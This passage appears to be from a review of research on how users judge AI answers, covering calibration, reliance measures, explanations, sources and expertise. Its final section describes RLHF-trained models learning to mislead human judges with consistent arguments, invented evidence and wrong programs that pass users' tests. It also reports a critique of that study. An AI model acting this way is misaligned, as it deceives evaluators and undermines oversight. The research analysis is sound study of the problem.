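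In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both measures to compare users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which researchers can read but users do not normally see. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probability of the option the model chose as its confidence. For short-answer trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true".

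In the study, 301 participants each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o. They saw the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the first experiment, they read the models' default explanations. In the second, the responses expressed one of three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and gave a long explanation, a short one or none.

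| | ECE, model | ECE, users, default | ECE, users, matched | AUC, model | AUC, users, default | AUC, users, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With default explanations, users were worse calibrated than the models, mostly because they were overconfident. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. They also found a discrimination gap, in that users were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not measurably better at judging answers on it.

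The calibration gap may partly result from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted an even spread of easy and hard questions for each model, so they included more hard ones than usual. The small GPT-4o answered 85% of the full set of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. A user who rightly expected the model's normal accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions explains the discrimination gap less easily, because the models answered the same questions.

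The earlier finding that longer explanations raise users' confidence but not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones also comes from this study. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a bare statement of certainty was about nine words long. Across all three models, average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

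The columns headed "matched" give the results when the wording fitted the model's confidence, so that it wrote "I am not sure" when its probability was low. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. The researchers got these results by selecting judgements from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match, so no participant used an assistant that consistently wrote this way. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results, which somewhat exaggerates the improvement. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the cut-offs they tried gives an AUC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20, still better than with default explanations.

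The improvement also came from the model's estimates of its own reliability, which the wording conveyed to users. Nothing suggests that people became better at judging the model's reasons, and they didn't choose better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A user who knows that an answer is doubtful still needs some way to find the right one. These models are also several generations old, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current assistants.

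### Why trust ratings are not enough

A single rating of how far people trust an assistant cannot show which of its answers they would reject, although it is much easier to collect. People also don't always rely on the advisers they trust most or reject those they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but takes the advice because it is the best available.

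Ratings partly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI also followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. Even a perfect correlation would not have shown whether people accepted the right advice. For automated alarms, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes an alternative measure, which is how far people shift their threshold when the system raises an alarm.

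### Taking the user's first answer into account

A user who accepts a right answer may have known it already. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice, and then let them change their minds. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness, and calculate two rates:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user switches to the right answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

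Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user keeps the right answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Measures differ in what they count as an error of reliance. Suppose a user first gives a wrong answer, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the user keeps it. Raees and Papangelis note that the traditional measure counts this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues don't count it, because the AI only confirmed a mistake the user had already made.

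In one experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of them. One group also saw which words had influenced the AI. When people were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 38.9% of the time in that group and 29.6% in the group without explanations (RAIR). When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 69.5% and 71.9% of the time (RSR), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust ratings were almost identical (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), so measuring only trust would have missed the difference in RAIR.

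Without explanations, people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time (an RSR of 71.9%) and a wrong answer for right advice 29.6% of the time. These rates are nearly equal, so people seem to have kept most of their first answers whatever the AI said. Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but putting the two rates into the formula gives a d′ of only about 0.04. With explanations, the rates were 30.6% and 38.9%, and d′ was about 0.23, though the published standard errors are too large to rule out chance as the reason for the improvement.

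Reading RAIR and RSR together guards against this mistake. When people simply become more willing to switch, RAIR rises and RSR falls. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern with explanations that included examples. They led to higher RAIR than explanations that only listed influential features, and lower RSR than no explanation.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its advice in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person rejected it in 80% of cases. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people only weakly distinguished right advice from wrong and strongly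 favoured their own first answer. They ended up right in about 52% of the disagreements, but would have been right in about 62% if they had always adopted the AI's advice.

People may stick to their first answers partly because the experimenter asked them to commit to one. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some form of this two-step procedure, but most people who ask ChatGPT a question do not write down their own answer first. The procedure also works only with people who can attempt the task, so researchers would learn little from it about readers who have no idea what the answer is and who depend most on the explanation.

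### An example with reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Palod and colleagues designed their experiment for such readers. They recruited high school graduates and gave them physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the Joint Entrance Examination (JEE) Advanced, a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged the AI's answers to eight problems. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

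One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a justification of the answer, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer. A model wrote both sides and was told to argue each way whether or not the answer was right. For a correct answer to a calculus problem, the case against it mainly listed mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting to halve the result, but identified none in the solution itself.

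Palod and colleagues report H, which they call recall, and the overall accuracy of people's judgements. Half the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F, which means F = 1 + H − 2 × accuracy. For the reasoning trace, H was 0.760 and accuracy was 0.604, so F = 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 ≈ 0.55. The table shows this calculation for every group, with d′ and c. Its last column shows the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust.

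| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 | 44% |
| Justification | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 41% |

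In the study by Palod and colleagues, people told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with the trace (d′ = 0.58) and the two-sided explanation (d′ = 0.54). The difference was in bias, because those who read the trace were more willing to accept any answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications are persuasive but not informative, and that only the two-sided explanation genuinely helped people tell right from wrong, but the d′ values don't support so sharp a distinction.

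The argument for the two-sided explanation is that it was the only one with which people both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone. But users also get better at telling right from wrong if their acceptance of right answers rises much more than their acceptance of wrong ones. With the trace, acceptance of right answers rose by 15 points and acceptance of wrong ones by about 2. A separate table of acceptance rates, whose figures differ slightly, shows acceptance of wrong answers falling with the trace, from 54.2% to 54.0%.

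The paper also states that traces and justifications increased false trust compared with showing only the answer. But in its own figures, false trust was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that these participants knew too little to judge the answer alone. That seems right, and it means that people probably learned something from the explanations.

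None of these differences is firmly established. Each group made about 200 judgements. If these were all independent, each d′ would have a standard error of about 0.18, and the trace's lead of 0.38 over the bare answer would be about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. The difference in bias between the trace and the two-sided explanation would be nearly two standard errors. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made eight judgements and four of the problems were the same for everyone.

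The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83% of the justifications helpful, even though a different model had written them, but only 56.5% of the traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer more often (87% of the time, versus 36% when they did not) but judged it correctly less often (56% versus 67%).

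### When most answers are right

Palod and colleagues deliberately made half the answers wrong. If nearly all had been right, people could have done well by accepting everything, and the kinds of explanation would have been hard to compare. Outside the laboratory, an assistant may be right far more often, which changes how much the same ability to tell right answers from wrong ones helps users.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and a user accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as the group that saw the trace. Out of every 100 answers, the user would accept about 68 of the 90 right ones and reject between four and five of the 10 wrong ones. That makes about 73 correct judgments, compared with 90 if the user had accepted every answer. The next table gives the results for other levels of AI accuracy, and for the group that saw arguments for and against.

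| AI's accuracy | Correct judgements, accepting everything | Correct judgements, trace group's rates | Correct judgements, two-sided group's rates | Right answers rejected per error caught, trace group's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 66% | 5 |
| 99% | 99% | 76% | 68% | 53 |

The two groups are equally accurate when half the answers are wrong, but the trace group is more accurate when few are wrong, because it accepts answers more readily. Which kind of explanation gives the best accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is right. The table assumes that people's acceptance rates stay the same however often the AI is wrong, although people who rarely saw an error would probably accept answers more readily.

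Adjusting the threshold would not help this user much. With a d′ of 0.58 and an AI that is right 90% of the time, he would make the most correct judgements by accepting practically everything. With a d′ of 2, the best threshold would raise his accuracy to about 93%. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when a person with AI does better than either alone. The more accurate the AI, the better a person has to discriminate to meet that standard.

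All these figures treat the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. In the 90% case, the user wrongly rejects about five right answers for every error he catches. Using his judgement therefore pays if accepting a wrong answer costs him more than about five times as much as rejecting a right one. More generally, it pays when the cost of a false acceptance, divided by the cost of a false rejection, is greater than

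[p × (1 − H)] ÷ [(1 − p) × (1 − F)]

where p is the share of the AI's answers that are right. For a pub quiz the two costs are about equal, and the user should accept everything. For the man with the statin, accepting a false assurance that some drug is safe to take with it could mean muscle damage, while rejecting a true one may cost him only a call to the pharmacist.

If he called the pharmacist about every answer he rejected, and the pharmacist was always right, he would make about 26 calls per 100 answers and end up with the right answer about 94 times instead of 90. Those calls would catch four or five of the ten errors, compared with two or three if he called about 26 answers chosen at random.

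## When explanations help people catch errors

With a good explanation, the man taking the statin could check some doubtful answers himself instead of taking the time to call a pharmacist. But the explanation could also persuade him that there is nothing to check. In some experiments, explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether or not the answers were right. In others, people who saw explanations corrected more of the AI's mistakes.

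### The cost of checking

Evidence that explanations persuade people dates back to systems much weaker than today's assistants. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer LSAT questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved their decisions, but adding explanations didn't improve them further and only made people more likely to accept a recommendation, even a wrong one. This was puzzling, because a bad explanation should give people a reason to doubt the recommendation.

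Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an assistant says that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 89 × 97. Finding those factors by hand is slow, but multiplying them takes less than a minute. If the assistant gave the same factors for 8,641, which is prime, the reader could spot the error even faster by checking the last digit, since 9 × 7 ends in 3. If the assistant wrote only that "the number fails a standard test for primes", it might be describing its method faithfully, but the reader would still have to check the number from scratch. Fok and Weld add that most decisions can't be checked easily, whatever the explanation. For example, a loan officer can't find out today whether an applicant will default in three years.

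People may also choose not to check an AI's answer when they could. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so over-reliance is often a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. In hard mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers less often when it also highlighted its path, because tracing a path takes less effort than finding one. Explanations that were harder to read helped less, and a larger reward for accuracy reduced over-reliance.

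In a simplified form of this argument, a reader gains by checking when

q × v × L > k

where q is the chance that the answer is wrong, v is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose an error would waste an hour, and a five-minute check would catch 80% of errors. If the reader thinks 20% of such answers are wrong, a check saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 60 = 9.6 minutes on average, so it is worth five. If a convincing explanation lowers the reader's estimate to 5%, the saving falls to 2.4 minutes and the reader skips the check. But if the explanation also points to the exact sentence in a source, so that the check takes only one minute, checking is worthwhile again.

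An explanation can make an answer easier to check while also making checking seem less necessary. Some designs try to counter that by forcing people to reflect before they accept an answer, but most assistants let the reader decide whether to.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately and together. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question, people saw an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time. The answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links. The table adds d′, calculated from the acceptance rates.

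| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible.

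Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and the size of the effect did not differ reliably between the two. People also couldn't tell good justifications from bad ones. Without links, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

Links to sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When people did click, they spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). If Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37% of the time when they clicked, 24% when they had links but ignored them, and about 20% when they had none. Even when they clicked, they usually accepted the wrong answer, although the sources were mostly accurate. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to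 begin with.

An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting itself. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, so Brazil had roughly half the total. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction. People accepted 70% of those answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent and about 73% when there was no explanation. Most people still accepted these answers, even though they could have found the error without leaving the page. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

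Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. A participant who had accepted its answer noticed the mistake only on a second attempt, after checking sources.

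### Checking answers against documents

Following a link takes effort, so people might catch more errors if the evidence were already in front of them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, of which 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs a search tool ranked most relevant, and a third saw only an explanation written by a language model.

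The group with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, against 71.5% for the group with the article and 64.7% for the group with paragraphs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (80.8%, 85.7% and 83.1%). Since 30% of the answers were wrong, these figures are enough to estimate the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

F = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c | Seconds per correct judgement |
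|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | −0.35 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.07 | 33 |
| Explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | −1.15 | 25 |

By this estimate, all three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The explanation mostly made people more willing to say "correct", so those who saw it missed more than half of the errors. These are rough estimates from group averages, and d′ is imprecise when H is close to 1. If 90% of the answers had been right and acceptance rates had stayed the same, the group with explanations would have been the most accurate, with 92% correct judgements against 89% for the group with the article. It would still have missed more than twice as many errors as the article group.

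The participants had good reason to trust the explanations, because Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, the researchers had asked the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong anyway. A reader who took the explanation for an independent check would naturally defer to it, and this group also could not open the article. The experiment is therefore a severe test, because people had to rely on a one-sided explanation that they believed was impartial.

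The explanations also reduced accuracy more when the answer was a list or a summary. When it was a single fact, such as where a study took place, accuracy was similar in all three groups. One article reported that feeding predators reduced their raids on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The false version claimed a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. Checking that version means comparing several claims with the article, so accepting the explanation saves more effort.

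In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with two documents of evidence that people could click to open. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a control group saw the verdict and a certainty score without an explanation. People then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

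| Shown with the verdict and evidence | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, and d′ was about 1 in each. Explanations here neither led people to accept more wrong verdicts nor helped them reject those verdicts. But fewer people opened all the documents in the two groups with explanations (55% and 57%) than in the control group (83%). Perhaps the explanations gave people enough information to skip some of the reading without doing worse.

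Nearly everyone in this experiment opened some of the evidence, whereas most people in Kim and colleagues' study never followed a link. A plausible reason is that opening a box beside the verdict takes less effort than reading a website. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Warren and colleagues told people that the evidence was reasonably reliable, and people could choose "do more research" without saying that the verdict was wrong. In a trial run with no time limit, people had concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make them consider its output.

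### Logic problems and visual puzzles

The best evidence that explanations can expose errors comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave ten LSAT questions to 80 science and engineering students, split into four groups of 20. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the other three groups also saw one of the following: the model's explanation, an explanation that an expert had written for Bansal and colleagues' study, or the probability the model gave to each option.

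| Shown with ChatGPT-5's answer | Agreed when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations corrected more of its mistakes than students who saw the answer alone, so the explanations did more than persuade. They were also the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. The measure of correction was strict, because a student who rejected a wrong answer and then picked another wrong option got no credit.

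The evidence for improved accuracy is fairly strong, but the evidence for improved error correction is weaker. Cohen and colleagues print the same test statistic for both results, which suggests a copying error, and they report pairwise comparisons only for accuracy. The 20-percentage-point gap in error correction would be about 2.7 times its standard error if each group's 80 judgements of wrong answers were independent, but they all concerned the same four questions. Even with explanations, students corrected fewer than half of the mistakes.

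The results were quite different for visual puzzles, in which a person works out which missing shape completes the pattern in a grid. People who read explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. People who saw probabilities from a different model corrected 37.5%. The differences in correction rates across all the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

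In another experiment, 27 people solved such puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heat map of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, people were right about a third of the time before and after they saw the explanation.

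In both tasks, everything needed to check the answer was on the page, so having the material is not enough. The explanation also has to make that material easier to use. An LSAT question is a short argument in words, so the reader can compare an explanation with it line by line. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader first has to turn the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the difference in results, and it fits Fok and Weld's argument well. However, the two tasks also used different models and explanations, so the experiments can't isolate the cause.

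Payment may also matter, since a reward for accuracy makes checking more worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues paid people for each correct answer, while Kim and colleagues paid a fixed sum. But payment can't explain the whole pattern. People doing the visual puzzles earned the same reward as those doing the LSAT, and Warren and colleagues found no persuasion even though they paid a fixed sum.

### Step-by-step reasons and ranked lists

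A doctor using an assistant can check its explanation against the patient's scans. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

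| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gain over no AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 |
| Ranked list | 65% (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 |
| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 |

The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations from GPT-4. Only the step-by-step format gave a statistically significant gain over no AI (95% confidence interval, 5.3 to 19.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists recognize and correct the model's mistakes.

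Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when it included a step-by-step argument as when it gave only the diagnosis, so the argument did not help them catch more errors. They also followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the steps behind it were faulty (94.0%) than when they were sound (90.8%). This doesn't suggest that they were judging the advice by the quality of its reasoning, although some may have already known the diagnosis.

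Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. A radiologist who follows right advice nine times in ten could gain up to 4.5 percentage points from one more right answer in 20, a large part of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups. Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, the step-by-step group was still ahead. When they looked only at cases where the model did equally well in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step explanations, but this test leaves out many of the cases where the AI's help could have made the most difference.

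The ranked list did worst, though doctors are used to considering several possible diagnoses. Its first item was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis appeared further down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so doctors stop considering other possibilities. That wouldn't explain errors in the three cases where the right diagnosis was on the list. The short reasons may have given doctors too little help in choosing between the items, so that they relied on the ranking. The model also made more mistakes in this format, and some may have been harder to spot.

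A longer explanation was not enough by itself, since the ranked lists were longer on average (209 words) than the step-by-step arguments (189). It seems to matter more whether the format helps the reader test one answer or presents several and implies which to choose. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the group that saw arguments for and against an answer also had more than one possibility to consider, but had no ranking to rely on.

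### Whether expertise protects people

Even experts often follow wrong advice, though expertise should reduce over-reliance. Someone who knows a subject well can check an explanation faster and notice more of its mistakes. Radiologists, for example, diagnose scans for a living, whereas the high school graduates in Palod and colleagues' study usually couldn't solve the problems themselves.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) studied 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the radiologists saw suggested categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The suggestions appeared to come from an AI, but the researchers had written them. They made the first ten correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

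| Experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong in more than half of those cases. Real systems make far fewer errors than this one, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings, so the figures don't show how often radiologists defer to wrong advice at work. The figures also compare wrong advice with right advice, so some of the drop may reflect the loss of useful help. Radiologists working alone might also have scored below 80%.

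A more recent trial tested physicians who had learned about the weaknesses of AI. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the trial, which measured how far doctors defer to ChatGPT-4o. Sánchez reports that the 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions. For half of them, chosen at random, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the ones who received unaltered suggestions. The training did not prevent this harm, though it may have reduced it; the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

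This trial also compared bad advice with better advice and had no group without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study that did measure accuracy without AI. Among 223 healthcare professionals, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy below that baseline. The review also says that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

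Deference may have little to do with AI in particular. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. People who defer to a competent adviser are usually right to do so. An explanation can help them catch the adviser's errors only if they can test it without redoing the adviser's work.

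Sánchez suggests that AI has helped doctors more with some tasks than with others because its output is easier to check in some tasks. During a colonoscopy, software can mark a possible growth on the screen, and the doctor can immediately examine that spot. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with such software and 40.4% without it. Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those who couldn't scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis because neither trial tested it.

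Even an easy check covers only what the AI has pointed out. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers examined scans with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A doctor can recheck a marked spot in seconds, but has to search the whole of an unmarked scan as if the AI were not there.

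## Whether better models make their errors easier to see

A more accurate model gives users fewer wrong answers, but those that remain may be harder to spot. Training can improve a model's ability to solve problems and explain its solutions, but it can also improve its ability to make any answer look right.

### How training on approval rewards appearance

Developers commonly train assistants on people's preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, because asking a person about every response would cost too much. They then adjust the assistant to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

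Developers want correct answers, but the people who compare responses can reward only what looks correct to them. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and people approve of 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 65%. If it learns to defend wrong answers so well that people approve of 70% of them, its approval rate rises to 80%, although it still answers only half of its questions correctly. To reach 80% approval without becoming more persuasive, it would have to answer 80% of the questions correctly.

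The reward for being right also shrinks. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one now raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points instead of 50. How far this happens in practice depends on how many errors people catch and on which improvement is easier for the model to learn.

### An experiment and a failed replication

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes people worse at spotting its errors. They trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People could read the passage and had three minutes to judge the answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to judge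 it and could run their own tests.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model based on judgements of similar arguments and another based on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | Mistaken judgements overall, before and after |
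|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the training, people's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. Before it, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. The training made these arguments more consistent and their made-up evidence more convincing. Wrong programs often passed every test people wrote and were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

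However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in that study's code. During training on the reading task, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), from an average of about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what was left. The code gave the reward model none of the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had no basis for scoring correct answers above wrong ones.

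Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward. They used a newer model, let it reason step by step, and gave the full passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues had told them that limiting the information was deliberate, since real evaluators cannot check everything. That is a reasonable argument for limiting what the judge sees, but not for hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer.

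This is good evidence that the original experiment exaggerated the problem, at least for the reading task. It doesn't show that the training left errors easy to see, because Chandna and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the new outputs. Their model was wrong 28% of the time, and people might have missed many of those errors. Chandna and colleagues also didn't rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is.

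### The balanced verifiability score

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure verifiability separately from accuracy. Raters judge whether an answer is correct, once without the explanation and once with it. The first verdict, together with whether the answer is actually right, puts each answer in one of four cells. The score for a cell is the share of its answers that raters judge correctly when they have the explanation. The balanced verifiability score is the average of the four:

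v_bal = ¼ × (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

The table gives an example with 100 answers, of which 90 are right. The rater accepts every answer that comes with an explanation.

| Cell | Answer | Verdict without explanation | Number of answers | Judged correctly with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
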